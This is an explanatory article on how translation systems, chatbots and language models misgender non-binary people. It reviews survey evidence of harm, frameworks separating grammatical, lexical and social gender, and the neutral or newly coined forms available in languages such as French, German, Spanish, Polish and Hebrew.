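# Misgendering of non-binary people by language technology in languages with few gender options

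## What misgendering is and why language technology can cause it

Misgendering means referring to or addressing a person with gendered words that do not match their gender or the forms they have asked for. These words may be pronouns, titles or nouns such as "waitress", and in many languages adjectives and verbs can also have gendered endings. Some people misgender others on purpose, many do it by accident, and software does it too. Translation systems, autocomplete, meeting summarizers and chatbots produce sentences about people, often with no information about those people's gender. In a language with few forms besides the masculine and the feminine, they usually use one of those two, and either may be wrong for a non-binary person.

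"Non-binary" covers anyone whose gender is not simply man or woman. *Non-Binary Clients’ Experiences of Psychotherapy* applies the term to people who identify with both genders, a third gender or none (agender), and to people who move between genders (genderfluid). Many are also transgender, meaning their gender differs from their sex assigned at birth. Others reject that label because they see the split between transgender and cisgender (everyone else) as another binary. Estimates of how many people are non-binary vary a good deal. *Beyond the gender binary at work* (Hennekam and Beauregard, 2025) cites figures of 0.06% of the population of England and Wales in 2021, 0.3% of Dutch people aged 15 and over, and about 3% of American adults under 30. Many countries do not count non-binary people.

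Pronouns do not reliably indicate a person's gender, even in English, as Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and some people who use "they" are not non-binary. Others use a neopronoun, a newly coined pronoun such as "xe" or "ze". One person may use several sets of pronouns, or accept "she" at work and ask for "they" everywhere else. In *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024) report results from a large survey. Among non-binary participants who had asked others to use a different pronoun for them, 57% used only "they", 35% used several sets or some other pronoun, 5.5% used only "he", and 2% used only "she".

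Neutral words can also misgender people. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, a Microsoft project on AI-written meeting summaries, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) count neutral language as misgendering when the system has access to the person's gendered pronouns. For example, a trans woman who has asked for "she" can fairly object to being called "they" in the minutes. Writing "they" for everybody therefore shifts some of the misgendering onto people who use gendered pronouns.

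Dev and colleagues define a related harm, erasure, as invalidating or obscuring non-binary identities, whether on purpose or not. Their example is Genderify, a service that claimed to identify people's gender from a name, email address or username and had only two possible answers. Erasure can happen without a wrong pronoun. For example, a sign-up form that offers only "male" and "female" erases non-binary users and makes them misgender themselves to get past it.

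### How a program arrives at a gendered word

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then takes the likeliest token, or draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing. After "The engineer forgot", the next token might be "his", "her" or "their", and the program has to pick a token even if nobody has said who the engineer is. Dev and colleagues measured such probabilities in BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. They gave it short sentences stating that someone has a certain occupation, with the pronoun left blank. For stereotypically male occupations, "he" had an average probability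 of 0.58 and "they" 0.13. For stereotypically female ones, "she" had 0.42 and "they" 0.11. "Xe" had about 0.00002 in both. With these probabilities, a program that always takes the likeliest word never writes "they", while one that draws at random sometimes would. BERT is old, and today's chat models get further training and follow instructions, which can change the probabilities a great deal, but they still select each token based on its probability.

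Translation adds a difficulty, because the target language may require information that the source does not contain. Finnish *hän* can refer to anyone, while English offers "he", "she" or "they". English "I am tired" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian man says *sono stanco* and a woman *sono stanca*, and the adjective needs some ending. A translation system also builds its output token by token, with the source sentence as part of the input. Where the source leaves gender open, patterns from the training text determine which form it produces. A human translator could ask the author or recast the sentence. One non-binary respondent to a survey by Dev and colleagues reported that Google Translate turned the French for "she and her wife got married yesterday" into "she and his wife got married yesterday". French *sa* agrees with the word for "wife" and doesn't indicate her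 spouse's gender. The English needed a possessive, and the system produced the one that usually goes with "wife", although the sentence began with "she".

The output of these systems may also influence the text that later systems learn from. Dev and colleagues describe a cycle of erasure that starts when developers train language applications on text in which nearly everyone is a man or a woman. The applications reproduce the misgendering and the gaps in that text, and readers treat the output as a source of truth. Some of those readers are writers, who then portray non-binary characters as stereotypes or leave them out, and the next models learn from what they write. The full cycle is a hypothesis. Dev and colleagues' own measurements, of text collections and models, bear on the first step. They rely on other people's research for the influence on readers and writers, and they don't estimate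 how large that influence is.

### The evidence of harm

The Canadian figures come from Trans PULSE Canada, a 2019 survey of 2,873 trans and non-binary people aged 14 and over. Jacobsen and colleagues analysed the 1,091 non-binary participants who had answered a question on how often people misgender them or use the wrong name. Of these, 59% said daily, 30% weekly or monthly, and 11% yearly or less. Among trans men and women in the same survey, the daily figure was 25%. Most non-binary participants (58%) felt very or quite upset when it happened, but only 13% corrected the speaker most or all of the time. Of those who used only "they", 76% reported daily misgendering, compared with 14% of those who used only "he", though the second group had just 50 people.

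Whether misgendering damages health is harder to establish. In the raw data, participants who rarely experienced it had less anxiety, less depression and greater well-being than those who experienced it daily. After Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted for age, income, disability, gender-affirming care, social support and several other factors, only a small difference in anxiety remained. People who reported weekly or monthly misgendering scored 0.56 points lower on a 20-point anxiety scale than people who reported it daily (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.06). The differences in depression and well-being were no longer distinguishable from zero.

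This surprised the researchers, who offer several explanations. The distress may be intense but brief. Depression scores were high throughout the sample, averaging 15 on a scale where 10 is the usual threshold for concern, which leaves little variation for misgendering to explain. Support from friends and community may also reduce the effect, and the analysis had already adjusted for support. If misgendering weakens a person's sense of belonging, that adjustment would hide part of the harm. Jacobsen and colleagues think misgendering probably has some bearing on depression, but their data cannot confirm this. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether misgendering makes people anxious or whether anxious people notice and remember more of it. An unmeasured factor could also cause both.

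In an earlier study of mostly binary trans people, McLemore (2018) found that more frequent misgendering went with more depression and stress but not with more anxiety, nearly the reverse of the Canadian result. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that McLemore did not control for confounding factors. Colson, Matsuno and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Misgendering, Invalidation, Pride, Community Connectedness, and Trauma Among Nonbinary Adults*, studied 610 non-binary people in the United States and Canada. Those who reported more misgendering also reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but these data too come from a single point in time.

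The link between misgendering and distress seems fairly secure, but its size and direction remain open. Papers on language technology sometimes go further. Sitaram and colleagues cite the Canadian study for the statement that continuous misgendering could lead to depression and suicidality. In that study, Jacobsen and colleagues review other research on both in their introduction, but their own adjusted results show no significant effect on depression, and they did not include suicidality as an outcome.

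Interviews give a better idea of what being misgendered is like. For *Burned out by the binary* (2024), Corby, Martinez and colleagues interviewed 29 non-binary employees about working life in general, and many brought up misgendering and burnout unprompted. Interviewees described the stress of being misgendered and the constant effort of anticipating it and managing their own reactions. They linked both to exhaustion, growing detachment from their jobs and a feeling that they were doing them less well. Support from colleagues and supervisors helped. The interviews show how participants understand the link between misgendering and burnout, but not how common burnout is among non-binary employees or how much of it misgendering causes.

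Misgendering is also common in hospitals. In *Healthcare experiences of LGBTQ+ people*, 38.7% of non-binary respondents said that hospital staff had misgendered them, compared with 1.1% of cisgender respondents from sexual minorities. Most of this research comes from English-speaking countries, but *Describing Non-Binary People's Encounters with the Healthcare System* draws on interviews with 21 non-binary people in Catalonia, where both main languages mark gender on adjectives as well as pronouns. Names and pronouns were a separate theme in those interviews.

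The Canadian questionnaire asked how often *people* misgender the respondent. Jacobsen and colleagues note that a wrong word from a relative or an employer may hurt differently from a stranger's. A wrong ending in a machine-translated letter might matter less than any of these, or more if the letter comes from a clinic and ends up in someone's file. Studies of misgendering by other people cannot show how much it matters.

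### What non-binary people expected of the software

Dev and colleagues put the question about technology to non-binary people directly. Through social media and mailing lists they found 19 respondents who were familiar with AI, and had them try out working systems for three tasks. Named entity recognition picks out the names of people, organisations and the like in a text. Coreference resolution works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The third task was machine translation, for which respondents used Google Translate. The survey asked about representational harm, which concerns how a group appears in language, and about allocational harm, which is the loss of something concrete such as a job or medical care. Converted from percentages into people, the answers were these:

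| Task | Could think of undesirable outcomes (of 19) | Ranked its representational harm highest | Ranked its allocational harm highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Coreference resolution | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Machine translation | 17 | 8 | 7 |

Misgendering came up for every task. For translation, many respondents described source languages whose pronouns do not show gender, where the nurse becomes "she" in English and the doctor "he". They also imagined serious medical and legal consequences. If a translated medical message applies masculine words to a non-binary patient who could be pregnant, a doctor may prescribe a drug without asking about pregnancy. Somebody could be refused a visa because evidence was mistranslated. For coreference resolution, one respondent entered two sentences about a football player called Alice Smith, the second of which began with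 "They", and the system linked "They" to the team. A program that counts how often a text mentions each person would miss that sentence, and over a whole archive it would undercount anyone who uses "they". Some non-binary people choose a common noun or a single letter as their name, and named entity recognition software did not always recognise these as names of people. A hiring system that scans applications for a name might then discard theirs.

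The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages because some describe failures that respondents produced on the spot. Translation leads as the most harmful task by two people in one column and one in the other. The survey explained the kinds of harm before asking what *could* go wrong, so respondents who know the technology would be expected to think of something. All but two respondents were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and most were researchers, software engineers or students. Dev and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the survey mainly as a trial of the questionnaire.

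A larger sample does not necessarily include more non-binary people. Sitaram and colleagues surveyed ten native speakers for each of 42 languages and dialects about guidelines for inclusive writing, and only 2% of participants identified as non-binary.

Dev and colleagues mostly surveyed people about technology for English, which at least has the gender-neutral pronoun "they". They also asked which pronouns respondents use in other languages. Some named pronouns such as *hen* in Swedish or *iel* in French. One listed the Swedish and Finnish pronouns and added that "many languages still do not have more commonly accepted gender-neutral pronouns".

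## The gender of words and the gender of people

One respondent told Dev and colleagues that many languages lack an accepted neutral pronoun. This complaint is about words, but whether a word misgenders somebody also depends on the person. English uses "gender" for both a property of words and a property of people, which makes it easy to treat a count of "she" as a count of women. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2021) separates linguistic gender, which belongs to words and their use, from sociological gender, which belongs to people. Few of the language-technology papers that Cao and Daumé checked had made this distinction.

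### Three kinds of linguistic gender, and a fourth thing

Cao and Daumé divide linguistic gender into three kinds. One kind, grammatical gender, sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. French *table* is feminine, so a green table is *une table verte*, but this doesn't imply that the table is female. French has two such classes and German has three. Some languages have many more, which are unrelated to men and women. English is usually said to have none, though some linguists disagree because of its pronouns.

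Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs". A word has it even when it refers to no particular person. In "Every son loves his parents", "his" sounds right because "son" means somebody male.

Referential gender exists only when a speaker uses gendered words about someone. The pronoun "she" in "Parker said she was late" has referential gender, and so does "policeman" when it refers to a particular officer who is a man. In "every policeman needs to hold others accountable", the word has only lexical gender.

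Sociological gender covers people's own experience of gender (or of having none), the way they express it, and the roles and expectations that others impose on them. Many people who hear "my cousin is a librarian" picture a woman. The grammar and the meaning of the words don't indicate a gender, so they must be relying on their expectations of librarians.

Misgendering a particular person is an error in referential gender, but any of the other layers can cause it. A translation system may copy the gender of a nearby noun, carry over the female meaning of a word like "waitress", or follow a stereotype about nurses.

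Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, divides gender somewhat differently from Cao and Daumé. Grammatical gender is much the same. Biosocial gender roughly corresponds to sociological gender, though Ackerman also includes the body. Ackerman places conceptual gender between these two, defining it as the gender that a speaker or listener assigns to somebody in order to classify them. For example, a guest lecturer might ask a colleague, "Did that student email you her follow-up questions yet?" The lecturer doesn't know the student and has guessed their gender from their looks and voice. If the student is non-binary and uses "they", the lecturer made the mistake when classifying the student, before choosing a pronoun. Cao and Daumé's nearest category, referential gender, describes the words that result from this guess rather than the guess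 itself.

Ackerman divides gender into three tiers. The exemplar tier holds a person's experience of other people, including traits such as hair, clothing and pitch of voice, which for most observers fall into two large clusters. The category tier holds the categories that the observer forms from that experience. The feature tier holds grammatical labels such as masculine and feminine. When people check whether a pronoun or an ending fits, they may consult the grammatical label, the category, or both, depending on the language. In the Russian sentence *zubnoj vrach prishla* ("the dentist came"), said of a woman, the adjective *zubnoj* is masculine to agree with the grammatically masculine noun *vrach* ("doctor"), but the verb *prishla* is feminine because the speaker thinks of the dentist as a woman.

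The model also implies that people who know many non-binary people may form less rigid categories and find the matching pronouns easier to process. Ackerman offers this as a prediction for others to test.

### Where the layers come apart

No layer determines another, as four cases show:

| Case | Grammatical gender | Lexical gender | Pronoun for the person | Person's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
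| French *la victime* ("the victim"), about a man | feminine | none | *elle*, sometimes *il* | man |
| German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") | neuter | female | *es* or *sie* | girl |
| English "the performer", about a man who does drag | none | none | often "she" on stage and "he" off it | man |
| English "the teacher", about a non-binary person who uses "she" | none | none | "she" | non-binary |

A French police report can call a man *la victime* without misgendering him, because the feminine gender belongs to the noun. The German word *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter because the diminutive ending *-chen* makes any noun neuter. Although the word's lexical gender is female, Germans may also call a man a *Mädchen für alles* ("girl for everything"), which roughly means a handyman.

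The last row matters most for language technology. A program is right to call this teacher "she" but wrong to conclude from the pronoun that the teacher is a woman. Names mislead in the same way. Ackerman gives the example of the activist Jeffrey Marsh, who is non-binary and uses "they" but has a first name that most English speakers take for a man's.

The number of genders in a language's grammar also doesn't necessarily match the number its speakers recognise. Buginese, a language of about five million speakers on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, has separate nouns for five genders, but its pronouns don't distinguish between them. Ackerman knew of no language whose grammar encodes more than two human genders, even where speakers recognise more. A language's having two grammatical genders is therefore poor evidence that its speakers recognise only two genders of people.

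### Misgendering and binarisation

A little notation helps to keep two different errors apart. Take one place in a sentence where the language requires a choice between gendered forms, such as a pronoun or the ending of an adjective. Let *F* be the set of forms that the language supplies there, and let *A* be the subset that a given person accepts in a given context. An output *f* misgenders the person when

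*f* ∈ *F* but *f* ∉ *A*.

For the tired Italian woman of the previous section, *F* is {*stanco*, *stanca*} and *A* is {*stanca*}. For an English speaker who is happy with either "she" or "they", *A* is {"she", "they"}, and only "he" or a neopronoun would misgender them. *A* can also depend on context. Someone who has not told their parents that they are non-binary may need "he" in a letter to the family home and "they" at work, although their gender is the same in both places.

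This definition doesn't include the words "man", "woman" or "non-binary", so a system that has the forms a person accepts can avoid misgendering them without information about their gender.

Binarisation is the treatment of sociological gender as if it had only two values. In practice it is usually a function that takes a word as input and returns either "man" or "woman":

*b*: *F* → {man, woman}, with, for example, *b*("she") = woman.

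This function infers a person's gender from a word form that doesn't settle it, and it cannot return a third answer or "unknown". A program that read "she" and returned "probably a woman, possibly not" would still infer gender from a pronoun, but it would not binarise. Programs can also binarise people from other inputs, as Genderify, a service that Dev and colleagues criticised, did from names and email addresses.

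Binarisation and misgendering can each occur without the other. A non-binary employee might use "she" in English and ask for neutral forms in French. If the software correctly calls her "she" in an English meeting summary but stores "female" in her profile, it has binarised her without misgendering her. It misgenders her if it later uses that profile to write *elle est contente* ("she is pleased") in a French summary. Conversely, a system that calls a trans woman "they" in the minutes misgenders her without sorting anybody into two genders.

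### When no standard form fits

The set *A* can also be empty. Suppose Camille, a non-binary nurse, accepts neither masculine nor feminine forms in French, and a translator has to render "Camille is a nurse". Standard French has *infirmier* for a man and *infirmière* for a woman, so *F* has two members and *A* has none. Either choice misgenders Camille, even if the translator knows what Camille wants. If a system called a woman *infirmier*, better information about her would let it choose the right form, but Camille needs another form or another sentence.

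One solution is to enlarge *F*. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), a collection of English sentences with French translations, uses *infirmier.ière*, which joins the two endings with a full stop. French has no agreed standard for such forms. *FairTranslate* lists *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e*, *enseignant-e* and *enseignantE* for "teacher", and the pronouns *iel*, *al* and *ul*. Camille may accept some of these and dislike others.

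The translator can also reword the sentence to avoid choosing a gender for Camille. *Camille fait partie du personnel infirmier* means "Camille is on the nursing staff". *Infirmier* is still masculine here, but it agrees with *personnel* and doesn't describe Camille. The rewording changes the meaning slightly, since not every nurse is on a staff.

### Does the grammar of nouns for people carry social meaning?

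A critic could say that this separates words from people too neatly. Linguists often cite *la victime* because it is unusual. Jourdan and colleagues describe two principles of French gender. The first is internal cohesion, by which a noun determines the gender of its articles, adjectives and pronouns. The second is that in nouns for human beings, grammatical gender helps to convey the person's gender. Only the first applies to *la victime*, but both apply to *infirmière* and most other French names of occupations. English lacks the first and rarely has the second, since "nurse" is the same for everyone. In French, though, a listener will normally take a feminine occupational noun to mean that the person is a woman.

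Readers seem to draw such conclusions even where, under the traditional rules, they shouldn't. French, German and many other languages use masculine generics, which are masculine forms for mixed groups or for people whose gender is unknown. *Man Made Language Models* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) also includes reference to non-binary people in its definition of the term. If readers took these forms as neutral, *infirmier* would already work for Camille.

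Experiments suggest that people don't read masculine plurals as gender-neutral. Doyen and Todirascu describe a study by Gygax and colleagues (2008), who gave English, French and German speakers a sentence about a group, such as social workers. A second sentence mentioned men or women from the group, and participants judged whether it was a sensible continuation. English speakers followed stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, who had read masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for occupations that people associate with women.

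One explanation is competition. Since the writer could have used a feminine form and didn't, readers may infer that no women are involved. Storme (2026), in *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language*, reports tests with nouns that have one fixed gender and can refer to anybody, so the writer has no other form to choose. *Une personne* ("a person") is always feminine and *un individu* ("an individual") always masculine. Brauer and Landry had already compared these two nouns in 2008, and people thought of a woman in 30% of cases with *personne* and 16.9% with *individu*. Storme and Laura Delaloye Saillen extended the comparison to 14 pairs. Sixty participants read sentences about a person and rated that person's likely gender from 1 (certainly a man) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (certainly a woman). In one example, a pop star invited to chair a jury was called either *une vedette*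 or *un talent*. Masculine nouns moved the answers towards "man". The estimated difference was 0.94 on the statistical model's underlying scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 1.41. Feminine nouns, however, didn't move the answers towards "woman".

Storme, Manon Dhuicque and Sharon Peperkamp then found that extra agreement adds to the effect, testing 108 participants on written sentences and 108 on spoken ones. In writing, the gap between masculine and feminine nouns was 0.88 without an extra agreeing word. It grew by 0.42 with a word whose ending differs only in spelling, such as *arrivé* or *arrivée* ("arrived"), and by 0.27 with one whose ending also differs in sound. In speech, the gap grew by a little over 0.2 in both conditions, which is surprising for the silent endings because *arrivé* and *arrivée* sound the same. Storme suggests that hearing a word may activate its spelling. But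 the 90% interval for silent endings in speech runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so this result needs to be replicated.

Worldcrunch's *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language* collects several arguments that critics in Germany make against experiments of this kind. The philosopher Philipp Hübl objects that most experiments ignore stereotypes. The newer French work partly addresses this. In a study of advertisements, Storme and Martin Storme first had 90 people estimate the share of women among the intended readers of a baseline version, then had 90 others do so for masculine, doubled (such as *étudiants et étudiantes*, "male and female students") and neutral wordings. When the baseline was evenly split between women and men, the doubled and neutral wordings both raised the estimates compared with the masculine, and doubled forms did more to counteract stereotypes. Tomas Kubelik, an expert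 on German, argues that the questions make participants think about sex. Storme and Delaloye Saillen tried to disguise theirs among questions about age and education, but a scale from "man" to "woman" still invites an answer in those terms. The linguist Franz Rainer says that the bias is usually small and nearly vanishes once there is context. Experiments with single sentences can't test that claim, and most of what translation systems and chatbots write has context.

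Even if the bias is robust, grammatical gender only correlates with the gender of people. *Une vedette* did not suggest a woman as strongly as *un talent* suggested a man, so readers don't simply convert one into the other. The nouns or sentences may have evoked male stereotypes, or readers may lean towards men in general and the feminine only cancels this out. On either explanation, readers combine grammar with other evidence. A tendency across readers also can't settle the gender of one person. Most people whom French speakers call *infirmière* are women, but inferring from the word that someone is a woman fails for people like Camille.

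The experiments also treat gender as binary. Their scales run from man to woman, with the midpoint standing for uncertainty, so a participant who pictured a non-binary star had no way to report it. Storme says explicitly that the advertisement study leaves non-binary people aside. Wording that brings more women to mind may not help non-binary people, and *étudiants et étudiantes* mentions only male and female students.

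The objection is partly right, in a way that supports Camille. To the extent that readers take the masculine *infirmier* to mean a man, somebody who objects to it is objecting to a meaning that other people hear. This counts against the common defence that using *infirmier* for everybody is only grammar.

### Who decides which form is correct

The notation doesn't specify why a form belongs in *A*. The simplest answer is gender self-determination. In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Cao and Daumé cite the linguist Lal Zimman for the principle that each person is the "ultimate authority" on their own gender identity, and that language plays an important part in determining it. On this principle, a correct reference uses the forms the person asks for. This fits the fact that nobody else has access to a person's experience of gender, and developers can apply it by having software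 ask people which forms to use. But a person's authority over their identity doesn't extend to a shared language. Camille can decide to use *iel*, but can't make every reader of a hospital letter understand it. The principle also gives little guidance about people who have died or haven't been asked.

Others tie gender to sex. In what Cao and Daumé call the "folk" view, anatomy or chromosomes define a person's gender, there are two genders, and nobody's gender changes. They reject this view but acknowledge that it is widespread in science and in many societies. It implies that "she" is correct for a female person, whatever pronoun that person asks for, and that some outputs that count as misgendering under self-determination are accurate. Its defenders can point out that many speakers learned pronouns this way and that its standard doesn't depend on each person's wishes. They can also accept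 the whole taxonomy of linguistic gender, because that taxonomy doesn't settle what a pronoun should be based on.

The view is less accurate as a description of how people use pronouns. Speakers rarely know anybody's chromosomes and go by appearance, voice and name. They call some men "she" on stage. The view also doesn't clearly account for intersex people, whose bodies don't match the usual criteria for either sex. Linguists have long used the term "natural gender" for systems in which pronouns supposedly follow sex, but McConnell-Ginet calls natural gender a myth in *Gender and its relation to sex*. None of this proves that pronouns *should* follow identity. Cao and Daumé say their own position is normative and rests on the harm that systems built on the folk view can do to trans people.

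It may be a mistake to treat pronouns mainly as statements of fact. Kukla and Lance argue in *Telling Gender* that when people ascribe a gender to someone, whether in a statement or through a pronoun, they are not primarily making a truth claim. *Variation in English gendered pronouns* likens English pronouns to honorifics, the forms speakers use to show respect or rank. Just as a person can call a judge "Your Honour" without having a view about what honour is, someone who ties gender to sex could use "they" for a colleague who asks for it. This gives people who disagree about gender a way to agree on a system's output, though not on whether "he" would have been false or only rude.

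All these positions come from debates largely in English, and Cao and Daumé concede that their framework is Western, particularly in separating sex, gender and sexuality. Their data include texts about hijras in South Asia, muxes in the Mexican state of Oaxaca and kathoeys in Thailand, but adding texts doesn't change the framework. In a community that doesn't make these distinctions, a question about someone's gender apart from their sexuality or social role may have no natural answer. Ackerman makes a similar point about the Navajo *nádleehí*, whom none of the English words "transgender", "queer" and "homosexual" properly describes. Calling all these people non-binary makes counting easier but may misrepresent how they see themselves.

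Asking which forms a person accepts avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require a label for their gender. But it still assumes that the list of forms is fairly stable. Hindi-speaking hijras use both masculine and feminine forms, and the mixture expresses their relation to their gender and their membership of the hijra community. A settings page that asks for one set of pronouns and applies it everywhere would not capture this mixture.

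## What forms languages offer to non-binary people

Languages differ in how often a sentence requires a choice of gender. The table shows this in eleven languages for the sentence "The doctor is tired and has lost their keys", about a non-binary doctor. It lists and counts the words that differ between a male and a female doctor, first in this sentence and then with a name, such as Alex, in place of "the doctor".

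| Language | Words that differ | Count | Count with a name | Forms for a non-binary doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | his / her | 1 | 1 | accepted pronoun "they" |
| Finnish, Turkish | none | 0 | 0 | the ordinary words |
| Swedish | none | 0 | 0 | accepted pronoun *hen* |
| German | *der Arzt / die Ärztin*, *seine / ihre* | 3 | 1 | rewording, coined pronouns and endings |
| French | *le / la*, *fatigué / fatiguée* | 2 | 1 | rewording, coined pronoun *iel*, signs inside words |
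| Spanish | *el médico / la médica*, *cansado / cansada* | 3 | 1 | rewording, coined pronoun *elle* and ending *-e* |
| Italian | *il medico / la medica*, *stanco / stanca* | 3 | 1 | rewording, coined ending *-ə*, asterisk |
| Polish | *lekarz / lekarka*, *zmęczony / zmęczona*, *zgubił / zgubiła* | 3 | 2 | rewording, neuter, coined ending *-u* |
| Hebrew | *rofe / rofa*, *ayef / ayefa*, *ibed / ibda*, *shelo / shela* | 4 | 3 | some rewording, no settled neutral form |
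| Arabic | "doctor", "tired", "lost" and the ending for "their" | 4 | 3 | some rewording, no settled neutral form |

The counts assume titles that distinguish women from men, although some female doctors in France and Italy use the masculine one.

Turkish *o* and Finnish *hän* can refer to a person of any gender, and neither language has gendered adjectives, so this doctor needs no special form. In Swedish, the possessive *sina* agrees with the keys rather than with the doctor, so gender comes up only when a later sentence needs a pronoun. Swedish then offers *hen*, a newer alternative to *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she").

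In German, using a name removes two of the three gendered words, and writing *die Schlüssel* ("the keys") removes the third. *Müde* ("tired") has no gendered ending here. In French, Spanish and Italian, the same changes leave a gendered adjective. A Spanish speaker can avoid it by using a noun, as in *Alex tiene sueño* ("Alex is sleepy"), which works for a person of any gender. Polish verbs are marked for gender in the past tense but not in the present, so a speaker can say *Alex nie ma siły i nie może znaleźć kluczy* ("Alex has no strength and can't find the keys"). Hebrew verbs are marked for gender in the present too. A Hebrew speaker can make the keys the subject, as in *le-Alex ein koach, ve-ha-maftehot ne'elmu* ("Alex has no strength, and the keys have disappeared"), but this no longer makes it clear that Alex lost them.

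A new pronoun would change little in this sentence in most of these languages, because the French, Spanish, Italian and Polish versions contain no pronoun that depends on the doctor's gender. The gendered words are articles, titles, adjectives and verbs, so someone who wants forms of their own needs new endings as well. English speakers only had to extend the use of "they".

### Speaking to the user

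English speakers rarely misgender the person they are talking to, because "you" has no gender. In many other languages, a chatbot can misgender its user. A Spanish chatbot that opens with *Bienvenido* has used the masculine form of "welcome". A Polish chatbot that asks whether someone has forgotten a password must choose between *zapomniałeś* (to a man) and *zapomniałaś* (to a woman). Polite Polish also uses *pan* ("sir") or *pani* ("madam").

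A chatbot in these languages also has to refer to itself, often with gendered verb forms. Polish "I have found" is *znalazłem* or *znalazłam*, and Hebrew "I know" is *ani yodea* or *ani yoda'at*. Developers can steer the chatbot towards phrases that avoid gender, such as *udało się znaleźć* ("it was possible to find"), though a whole conversation in that style sounds evasive.

A program may have to choose a gendered form only when it writes, or only when it speaks. French *fatigué* and *fatiguée* ("tired") sound the same, so a voice assistant can tell any user that they are tired, while a text chatbot has to choose an ending. In Hebrew, "you lost" is *ibadta* to a man and *ibadt* to a woman, but ordinary spelling leaves out most vowels and the two look identical, so only the voice assistant has to choose.

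German has no gendered verbs, but letters usually open with *Herr* ("Mr") or *Frau* ("Ms"). Lardelli and Gromann list several alternatives in *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*. The simplest is *Guten Tag* ("Good day") followed by the person's first name and surname.

### Rewording and new forms

The rewritten sentences about Alex are examples of neutralisation, which uses existing words to avoid gender marking. The other strategy adds new forms to the language, such as neopronouns, neomorphemes (newly coined endings) and typographic signs inside words. The translation scholar Ártemis López calls neutralisation indirect non-binary language, and calls the use of new forms direct non-binary language because it makes non-binary people visible.

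Research on German and Italian often divides the forms into "gender-neutral" and "gender-inclusive", which differs slightly from López's distinction. Lardelli and Gromann class the coined German ending *-ens*, from *Mensch* ("human being"), as gender-neutral because it doesn't indicate anyone's gender. It is direct by López's definition because it is a new form.

German has many proposed non-binary forms. The gender star in *Student\*in* separates the stem from the feminine ending and stands for everyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Speakers mark it with a brief pause. Some writers use a colon or an underscore instead. Some activists have designed a fourth grammatical gender in addition to masculine, feminine and neuter. In the SYLVAIN conventions of 2008, the counterpart of *ein junger Mann* ("a young man") is *einin jungin Lim*, where *Lim* means a person outside the two genders and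 the endings change with grammatical case. The NoNa system, designed by two non-binary activists, uses *eint gute Freund\*in* for "a good friend", while the De-E system uses *ein gute Lehrere* for "a good teacher". Both use the pronoun *hen* but have little else in common. Lardelli and Gromann's overview gives a selection of eleven German pronoun sets, including *xier*, *dey*, *ens* and *nin*.

Italian writers mostly change the last vowel. The doctor sentence could begin *L\* medic\* è stanc\** or *Lə medicə è stancə*. The asterisk has no sound and doesn't distinguish singular from plural. The schwa (ə) is the vowel at the end of English "sofa", so people can pronounce it. Its supporters first proposed a second sign for the plural, but many writers use ə for both. Leaving the vowel out works for *maestr* ("teacher") but not for the pronouns *lui* ("he") and *lei* ("she"), which would both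 become *li*, another Italian word.

In Spanish the new ending is *-e*, as in *le médique está cansade* ("the doctor is tired"). Unlike the older spellings with *@* or *x*, it is easy to say aloud. French has the pronoun *iel* and blends such as *celleux* (from *celles* and *ceux*, "those") and *froeur* (from *frère* and *sœur*, "brother" and "sister"), but adjectives such as *fatigué* ("tired") still need a neutral form. A common one is *fatigué·e*, with a raised dot.

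For Polish, Lardelli and Gromann summarise work by Szymon Misiek (2020), who describes people distorting or dropping verb endings, or replacing them with *-u*. With *-u*, the doctor is *zmęczonu* (tired) and *zgubiłu* (lost) the keys. Misiek also suggests the existing neuter, which Polish otherwise uses mainly for things, animals and children. Some people would find that insulting, as English speakers might object to being called "it".

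Non-binary people can prefer existing forms to the new ones activists propose. Marijana Šincek (2020) interviewed three non-binary speakers of Croatian. They often used the forms for their sex assigned at birth, switched between masculine and feminine, used the masculine plural as an equivalent of "they", or reworded sentences to avoid marking gender. Three people are too few to generalise from, but a system that offered only a coined pronoun would not have suited any of these habits.

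### Arguments for and against each strategy

Anyone can read neutral wording without learning a new form. It also suits people who haven't been asked their gender, and most authorities accept at least some of it. Supporters say it excludes nobody.

López objects that avoiding gendered words hides non-binary people. If a hospital newsletter uses no gendered words for a doctor, readers may still assume a man or a woman from the name, photograph or job. López therefore recommends direct forms for non-binary people. In Spanish translations of a book and two television series, López found that translators usually erased non-binary characters' gender or gave them the forms for their sex assigned at birth.

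Rewording can also change the meaning, as it did for Camille and the nursing staff. Spain's language academy, the Real Academia Española (RAE), complains about this in official Spanish. In its *Nota de la Real Academia Española* (2024), it says that *los viajeros* ("travellers") doesn't mean the same as *las personas viajeras* ("people who travel").

New forms keep the meaning and show that the person is neither a man nor a woman. Some people want that, but *médique* in a letter can also reveal a doctor's gender to relatives or officials who don't know it. A German reader who has never seen *xiem* has to work out that it is the dative of *xier*, and another non-binary person may use *hem* or *demm* instead.

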